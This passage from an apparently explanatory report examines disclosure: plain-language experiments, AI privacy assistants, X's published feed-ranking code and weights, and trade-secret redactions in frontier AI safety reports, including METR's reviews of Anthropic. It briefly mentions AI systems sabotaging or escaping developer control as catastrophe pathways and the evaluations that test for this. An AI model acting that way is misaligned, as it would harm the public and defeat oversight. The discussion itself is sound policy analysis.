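- **Deviation**, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments a small deviation is good, because the model was more accurate than the participants. When the model is badly wrong, a large deviation is better.

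Every version made the same predictions on the apartments used for these comparisons, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

Transparency helped people predict the model's prices only when the model had two features. It did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

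The researchers suspected information overload. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those then shown the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of transparency practically disappeared.

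These are strong experiments, with random assignment, preregistered hypotheses and a successful replication. But the participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so we can learn little from the results about an auditor who spends a week with a model. A table of multipliers also differs from a letter that names the main reason for a refusal. If anything, the fourth experiment suggests that the letter would be more useful, because a short note about what was odd helped more than a full view of the calculation.

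### AI assistants that read for people

Software can now supply the kind of help Obar had in mind. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, built a language-model assistant that guides people through a website's privacy policy without waiting for their questions. In a study with 100 participants, those with the assistant scored higher on comprehension (an average of 2.6 out of 3) and took less time than those without it. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, put a similar tool into a web browser. Their 22 users became more aware of privacy issues but had trouble deciding whether to trust the tool.

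*ReLay* (2026) compared AI-written summaries of research abstracts, tailored to each reader, with ordinary summaries written by humans. The 50 participants read both kinds and understood more with the AI version. Neither education nor health literacy significantly predicted who benefited. The AI summaries were also considerably shorter, which may explain part of the gain.

An assistant can misread the document. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) concluded that language models were not yet reliable enough to be an authoritative guide to privacy policies. Arbel, in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, found that language models made contracts shorter and clearer but sometimes misinterpreted legal terms or left things out. Models have improved since those tests, and few people have a lawyer to read the document for them. Most would otherwise spend less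 than a minute on it. Experts miss things too. When Schwarcz and colleagues checked their own reading of the insurance policy with several AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model found coverage issues in one case that they had missed at first.

A summary's influence on readers is harder to deal with than its errors. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing either the benefits or the harms of a debated health topic shifted people's attitudes and the policies they supported, especially among those who knew little about the topic. Sceptical readers may be influenced too. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) ranked AI summaries below user reviews, yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. A privacy assistant that plays down one clause could therefore steer people who believe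 they are discounting its advice. It matters who supplies the assistant, because a company summarising its own terms has a conflict of interest.

AI assistants reduce the attention that privacy policies demand from people, since a program can read every policy in full and a browser tool can show warnings without being asked. It is still unclear whether people then act differently. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) describes a system that scores risks and warns people as they browse, but leaves long-term studies of behaviour to future work. Results from comprehension studies also may not carry over to everyday use, because participants are trying to understand the policy, whereas people signing up for a social network are focused on joining.

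### Readers with no choice

Even a perfect assistant cannot negotiate with a company that offers everyone the same terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, point out that AI companies can use their terms to shift legal risks onto users and remove some of users' rights to sue. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined such terms from an EU consumer's position and found responsibilities that users cannot fulfil without breaking the terms. Clearer wording would make this contradiction easier to see, but users would still be bound by it. CK, likewise, had not chosen the credit agency that scored her and could not have switched to another. Only a law or a competitor with better terms helps with this kind of failure.

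Plain language can reduce misunderstanding, but it can't eliminate it or solve the other problems with disclosures. The insurance and privacy experiments suggest that the order and emphasis of the information matter at least as much as the vocabulary. Schwarcz and colleagues still think clear contracts are worthwhile when hardly any buyers read them. After a fire, the homeowner, an insurance agent or a lawyer does read the policy, and clear wording makes it easier to challenge an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay. Clear wording also helps regulators spot unfair terms before anyone makes a claim.

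## X's publication of its recommendation code

Very few people read source code, so publishing it helps the public only if experts study it and pass on what they find. On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, the selection of posts users see when they open the app. Anyone could download the code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Twitter became X that July. In 2026 X began publishing the code for a newer system based on Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

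### What Twitter released in 2023

Twitter released the code in two repositories, which are shared folders that also record every change to the files. The larger one held the programs that collect, rank and filter posts, and the smaller one held machine-learning code. Twitter said in its announcement, reproduced in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), that it had left out the training data and the model weights. Social Media Today reported that the company also left out code that could compromise users' safety or privacy, or weaken its defences against child sexual exploitation and manipulation. The release did include some safety code. X's guide to the main repository lists models that detect adult and abusive posts, and filters that hide posts or move them down the feed.

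Twitter did not supply everything needed to build the programs, and nobody could reproduce a real feed without the trained models. One programmer told Robison (2023), a reporter at Fortune, that without the models the release was "all hat and no cattle". Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, also called the release highly redacted, but saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

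Musk had promised to keep the code up to date, but X rarely updated it. The machine-learning repository changed as late as July 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the main one had 31 recorded sets of changes by September 2025, which is very few for a live service in two and a half years. Social Media Today slightly exaggerated when it wrote in January 2026 that X never updated the code.

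### How the feed ranks posts

In 2023 users posted about 500 million tweets a day, and the system had to pick a small number for each person. Gorrell, in *Twitter Open Sourcing Its Algorithm, Explained*, sets out the company's own description of the process, which amounts to these steps:

1. The system gathers candidate posts. In 2023 about half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from strangers whose posts seemed likely to interest the user.
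2. A neural network predicts the chance that this user will like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each chance by a number that the company has chosen for that action.
4. It adds up the results to get a score for the post, then adjusts the scores, for example to stop one author from filling the feed.
5. Filters remove posts that the user should not see, such as those from blocked accounts, and the app shows the best of the rest.

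Programmers also call the numbers in step 3 weights. Unlike model weights, these numbers, called engagement weights here, are a short list that people choose.

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that the real engagement weights were in Twitter's machine-learning repository, while the main repository sets them all to zero by default. Early press reports had said that Twitter withheld the weights. Twitter soon replaced the first set with a second, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75.

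Suppose the system must choose between a friend's holiday photo and a provocative claim about politics. The chances below are invented, and the example includes only likes and replies.

| | Photo | Political claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Like: chance × 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Reply: chance × 13.5 | 0.135 | 0.675 |
| **Score** | **0.235** | **0.695** |

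The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the political claim scores almost three times as high. One extra percentage point on the chance of a reply adds as much to the score as 27 extra points on the chance of a like. The formula does not account for whether the reply would be friendly.

Negative actions can reverse the result. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the weight for reporting a post was roughly −369. If the system also predicted a 0.2% chance that the user would report the political claim, it would subtract 0.738, and the score would fall below zero.

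### One learned model in place of many rules

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and to update it every four weeks. The code came out ten days later, as PPC Land reported. This time X removed the engagement weights, citing security, and it again included no trained model. *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks such releases give a pretence of transparency because nobody can use them for a real audit.

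The next big release, on 15 May, included a small trained model that outsiders could run, although X uses a larger one. A copy of the repository from that release has three commits, but the four-week schedule would have required five releases by then.

In July Musk went further, saying that X would publish its entire codebase once its staff had checked it for vulnerabilities, and would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August X published 10 to 15 times as much code as before, including the engagement weights. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, people who had posted at least ten times in a month could also download a file showing whether X had applied any labels to their account or posts. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* notes that the release also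 included the code for filtering out problematic content. The release was still well short of the entire codebase, because X withheld the full trained ranking model, the instructions it gives Grok for classifying posts, the system that auctions advertising space and several of the cutoffs its filters use.

In 2023, engineers chose hundreds of facts about each post for the ranker to use, such as whether it contained an image and how many followers its author had. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* contrasts this with the new Grok-based model, which learns what matters from the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to or shared. X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

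The code for the new system is less informative than the code X published in 2023. A reader of the 2023 code could see that the number of followers was one of the inputs, and could ask whether it should be. In the new system, whatever the network has learned about large accounts is in its weights rather than in the code. Thickstun thinks it is becoming harder for X's own engineers, as well as the public, to see how decisions are made.

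But some descriptions of the change exaggerate it. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told reporters that the old system counted actual likes and replies while the new one predicts them. In fact the 2023 ranker also worked with predictions, and X still chooses the engagement weights by hand. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found about sixty predicted actions, each with its own weight, and several fixed rules that adjust the total:

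- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- An author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to about the fifteenth place.

In August a like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen to 5. With those weights the photo in the example would score 0.15 and the political claim 0.27. If the claim came from a stranger, it would score about 0.20, still higher than the photo. Anyone could see from the published weights that X had reduced the advantage of replies but not removed it.

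### What the code revealed and what experiments revealed

Some of what readers found in the code in 2023 was already public. In a 2019 post for TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, Twitter had explained that a model scored each candidate tweet for relevance. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recognised the published algorithm as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm like those on most large platforms.

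Other findings did depend on the code. Without it, nobody outside the company could have worked out that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Messing found a boost for subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid service, and code that tracked how particular groups of users were doing, which Twitter then removed. The August 2026 code contains a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections and 26 visibility checks that apply to a post only if the reader does not follow its author. A post can therefore reach its author's followers but be hidden from everyone else, which helps explain why users who suspect that X is hiding their posts have struggled to prove it.

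The campaign group Amnesty International (2025) also examined the published code as evidence of X's responsibility for spreading false claims that fed racist riots in Britain in 2024. These claims blamed a Muslim asylum-seeker for a deadly attack. The code can support an argument that the recommender's design rewards provocation, but it cannot show how many people saw a particular false post because of the algorithm.

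To measure the algorithm's effects, researchers have to observe the running service. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other for seven weeks. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithm shifted their political views in a conservative direction, but moving people the other way had little effect. A likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so those accounts' posts remain in their chronological feed.

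Users were assigned their feeds at random, so this is strong evidence that the algorithm caused the shift, at least in that period and country. Someone reading the ranking formula could not have predicted the shift, because the formula assigns weights to likes and replies but not to politics. One researcher's comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) suggests how a political tilt could still arise. Populist and right-wing posts draw a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and emotional language, so a model trained on reactions learns to promote them without a programmer writing a rule to do so.

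Later research reached similar conclusions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study that found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to engagement itself, which can conflict with what people value. None of these findings required the code. The code is more useful for designing a calmer feed, because people can see which number to change and could test the change in a simulation. Lazzaroni, who works on a project of this kind, said that the January release was inadequate for it because the model was missing.

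### Yoo's case for disclosing more than code

The legal scholar Christopher Yoo had already argued in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (2024) that disclosures of code rely on the assumption that people who know an algorithm's inputs and their weights can tell how it will behave. Code can expose a forbidden input such as race, but an algorithm can discriminate without one if another input stands in for it or if its training data are biased. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from the company's past hiring decisions to prefer men. A reader can also mistakenly object to a sensitive input that developers included to correct for biased data.

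Yoo therefore wants three further kinds of information. Developers should disclose where their training data came from and what it covers, within the limits of copyright, privacy and security. They should disclose how they tested the system before release, including whether it could meet its formal target in ways they didn't want. Someone should also keep evaluating the system after release, because some behaviour appears only when it interacts with real users and other automated systems.

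X has never released its training data. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University said the data was one of the things he would most like to see, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the surrounding code. X could not publish the raw records, which show what individual users read and liked, but it could describe them by period, country and language. The published weights also don't show what happened when X tried other values, so outsiders cannot judge whether a reply weight of 5 produced a better feed than 13.5.

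X keeps changing the system, which further strengthens the case for continued evaluation. *X AI Algorithm Update*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads every release with the AI model Claude, lists five successive weights for the prediction that someone will mark a post "not interested". The weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while X raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. Relative to a like, the penalty therefore fell, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. This comparison doesn't show how the feed changed, because the model's predictions may have changed at the same time.

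Yoo still wants the code published, as part of a larger disclosure. X's code was an unusually valuable part because the engagement weights are people's decisions about what the feed should reward, and no dataset or test result would show those decisions so exactly. Code matters less in a system where developers leave such choices to training.

All this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. The December release left out the final switch for one new ranking rule, so Mick could only infer that the rule was active. Outside reviewers like those Musk promised could settle such questions, but only with access to X's servers.

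### Writing posts for the algorithm

People can also use the published weights to learn how to raise their scores. Soon after the January 2026 release, a post with more than 350,000 views said that X rewards users who "conversate". VentureBeat advised companies to have employees and partners engage with an announcement in its first ten minutes to "artificially spike" its apparent popularity.

Marketers did all this without any weights, which supports the usual objection that secrecy doesn't prevent gaming. Thickstun said that nobody could have drawn such conclusions from what X had released. In May, Glitchwire was still offering tips based on the old weight of 13.5 for replies, while admitting that the current figure was unknown. When X published the weights in August, a reply was worth 10 times as much as a like, not 27 times as under the old weights. Secrecy had left people gaming the system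 with worse information, which provided some protection, but it also meant that honest users were following bad advice.

People can misunderstand accurate numbers too. In August, reporting a post had a weight of −234 and liking it had a weight of 0.5, so many people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The system actually multiplies the report weight by the chance that a particular viewer will report the post. Reports are so rare that the weight has to be large to have any effect. X added a long comment to the code to explain this.

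So nobody can get a higher score with a fixed number of fake replies, though fake replies may still affect the model's predictions. An easier method is to write posts that invite replies, such as "Name a film everyone loves but you hate." This method meets all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for a real danger of gaming: replies are an imperfect measure of a post's quality, people can easily change their wording, the extra reach is worth the trouble, and the change doesn't improve the post.

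X responded in November by adding labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. By December the system was looking up those labels for the top 200 candidates in each feed. According to the published description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. X published this rule but not the instructions Grok uses to spot such posts. Honest authors therefore know what to avoid, while spammers have to find out by trial and error exactly what triggers the label. This seems a sensible limit on disclosure, though it prevents outsiders from checking whether Grok applies the label fairly.

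Frequent updates make this kind of disclosure hard to keep up with. The December release changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines. Few people would read that much code as a hobby, but with an AI model Mick could publish a summary almost at once. Such summaries can contain mistakes, but anyone with the repository can check them against the code.

### The plain-language duty in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a different kind of disclosure. Under Article 27, online platforms must set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them. For the 2023 feed, a useful description might have read:

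> We mainly show you posts that we expect you to react to. We count an expected reply much more than an expected like, because we want to encourage conversation.

Someone who cannot program could understand this two-sentence summary and disagree with it. X's repositories contain much more detail, but most users could not find the same information in them. But few people open terms and conditions, and a platform could write a much vaguer summary, such as that it considers "your interactions and interests". The two disclosures therefore work best together, because a journalist with the code could show what a vague summary left out.

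The EU's enforcement against X has so far had little to do with X's openness about its code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for what it found to be the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, as well as for defects in X's public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern Article 27 or the ranking of posts.

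The Commission has also pursued the recommender separately from the fine. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days* reports that in January 2026 the Commission extended an order for X to keep records about its algorithms and the spread of illegal content until the end of the year. Later that month it widened an existing investigation to cover whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender, including those of the move to a Grok-based system. X cannot settle that question with the code it published on GitHub, because the question concerns how the system affects people and what X did about those effects. Outside researchers would need the kind of data access that was at issue in the fine, since the repositories contain no record of which posts X showed to whom.

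## Published safety documents and trade-secret redactions at AI companies

X chose which parts of its recommender to show the public. Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, have less choice. California and the European Union already require safety documents from them, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But a developer can remove passages that it considers trade secrets, and readers then have to judge a safety claim without some of the evidence.

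### What developers must publish and what they must report

The rules apply only to developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train, counted in arithmetic operations. A guide by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them, compares the rules as they stood on 28 July 2026:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
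|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
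| Outside check | No audit | No audit | Annual audit | Independent evaluation of most new frontier models |

On this timetable, only the Californian and European rules apply in December 2026.

Most duties in the state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern catastrophes that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI system might contribute to such a catastrophe by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own, or escaping its developer's control.

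A large developer must publish two kinds of document. A frontier AI framework describes how the developer assesses risks, works with outside evaluators and protects its model weights from theft. A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially changed frontier model and summarises the risk assessments and their results. The developer sends other information only to the state. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, every three months, a summary of the risks from models that the developer uses internally.

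Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and METR describes the penalties in the other two states as similar. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The rule gives developers a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break.

A company that signs the EU Code sends the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model's architecture, capabilities and risks, but it has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, while Meta declined and must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

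Illinois also requires an audit by someone who understands frontier model safety and has no financial interest in the developer. The developer must supply the material the audit needs, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe.

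### What developers may remove

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan as they stood in September 2025. All four let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers had to describe and justify each redaction as far as they could without revealing what they had removed. The attorney general could ask for the full text under every bill except California's. California's bill, SB 53, became law two weeks after the article appeared and contains a redaction clause.

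Hattingh accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets, but objects that the bills always put the secret ahead of the public's interest in knowing about a catastrophic risk. Trade secrets can include research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a model has a particular ability. Suppose a developer invents an efficient way to test whether a model could help build a weapon, and a rival could copy the test from a one-sentence description. The developer could lawfully redact the whole method. Readers would learn that the model had passed a test but not whether it was hard to pass.

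Companies can also claim too much information as trade secrets. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, so under these bills a doubtful claim would stand by default. Hattingh doubts that an auditor the developer chose would have the interest or expertise to challenge it.

Hattingh proposes two changes. First, developers could not withhold a trade secret that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Second, developers would have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company and considering other ways to convey the information. The CJEU set a similar requirement for credit agencies, which must give disputed material to an authority or court to weigh. An attorney general's office might need technical help to judge how much a testing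 method is worth to a rival and how much the public needs to know about it.

### The espionage objection

In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Villasenor (2025) worries more about what governments collect. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, would have required companies to report how they protected certain model weights, as well as the location and power of their large computing clusters. Villasenor, a professor of law and engineering at UCLA, argued that a government database of this information would immediately have become a prime target for foreign state hackers, who could have used it to break into the companies. Hackers had already stolen the records of 21.5 million people from US government computers.

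This is a strong argument against gathering detailed security plans in one place, but a weaker one against publishing safety test results, which would not help anyone break into a data centre. Villasenor also accepts that transparency has a role, and says companies should not use trade secrecy to avoid liability. In a lawsuit, outside experts can examine source code under a court order that keeps it confidential.

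When a government needs a company's secrets, Villasenor wants it to promise expressly to keep them confidential. The promise would reassure companies, but could make publishing the information later costly for the state.

### When a state may publish a secret it has received

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property, so publishing it can be a taking.

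Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides to be allowed to sell them. From 1972, federal law promised to keep trade secrets in such data confidential. In 1978, Congress changed the law to let the agency publish health and safety data. The court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. Publishing data submitted under the promise would be a taking, because the company could expect secrecy, but it had no such claim for data submitted after the change, because it knew the terms. The court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation. Hattingh writes incorrectly that it struck down part of the law.

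The same reasoning would apply to AI. If a developer files a testing method in 2027 under a promise of confidentiality and the legislature orders the method published in 2029, the state may have to pay the developer. If the 2027 law had said that officials could publish whatever the public needed to understand a catastrophic risk, the developer would have filed knowing that its method might be published.

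A state can create an expectation of secrecy even without promising it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish tobacco products' ingredients where this could reduce risks to public health. The court held that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh fears that redaction clauses without exceptions will start a similar tradition for AI. This worry is reasonable, and a good reason to write exceptions into the laws before companies have relied on the clauses for years. A narrower version of Villasenor's promise could be compatible with such exceptions if it covered security plans and computing sites but not evidence about what a model can do.

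### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose and has let METR compare some of them with unredacted versions. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report (2025)*. In the report under review, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy, and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly.

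In the next, harsher review, METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

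That report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But METR pointed out in an updated review that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests, monitoring and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Redaction rules would not have helped readers here, because they cover only what a developer writes into a document and then removes, and material left out from the start leaves no visible gap.

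In August, the public and private versions of Anthropic's disclosure differed in wording, which mattered more than any omitted text. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a developer meets it if progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

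METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The public statement was a defensible reading of the central estimate, but it left out the most important doubt, an omission that only someone with both the public and private versions could have noticed.

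### The missing evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

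Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the material because it was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

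METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers could still examine part of the evidence, because METR published its analysis of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

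Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. All of these are above 1, so even without METR's preferred figure there are good grounds to think that progress on these tests sped up, though weaker grounds to think that it doubled. METR also said that the link between test scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

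The published scores included some from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with the Mythos model, and no lasting change in speed. The internal results make that argument hard to maintain. Outsiders therefore learned something important from even this heavily redacted study that they could not have worked out from released products.

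Readers have to take most of METR's explanation for the faster progress on trust. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters greatly to anyone planning for that year, but readers have to take it on trust too because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

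METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Cotra, who works at METR but had neither worked on the study nor seen the unredacted version, still concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

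Earlier redactions had mattered less. Sato explained on the forum LessWrong that the redactions in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. METR had left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Because METR can say whether a conclusion depends on missing evidence, readers can tell a harmless redaction from a serious one. None of the four bills Hattingh examined would have routinely given readers such an independent opinion.

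### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

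Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition with each other before public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because White gave reasons against publication but none against confidential access. Anthropic could have argued that each extra copy increases the risk of theft, or that a committee of politicians could not interpret the data. Anthropic could address both concerns by letting a few technically qualified people read the material on its premises, much as Illinois will allow for its auditors. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena the company, which would not require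 its consent.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic had already announced a partial answer on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators (2026)*. It said that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and a place to work. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

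OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Delaying is often better than redacting, because it gives the company time to fix a weakness and the public still gets the full findings. Many commercial secrets lose their value within a year or two, so companies could reasonably agree to lift redactions after a fixed period.

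METR had tried a looser arrangement earlier in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence it could publish but had no editorial control over the public report. Embedded staff can go further by following up a surprising figure with other data or with the person who produced it.

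Outside reviews depend on the company's goodwill. Halfway through the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of its team. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

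The law could make access less dependent on goodwill. The EU Code says that signatories should engage independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is similar to or safer than one they have already assessed. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. Evaluators should also have enough information and computing power, and may need a version of the model with few safeguards. These provisions govern access to the model more than access to a company's research records, which METR needed to study acceleration.

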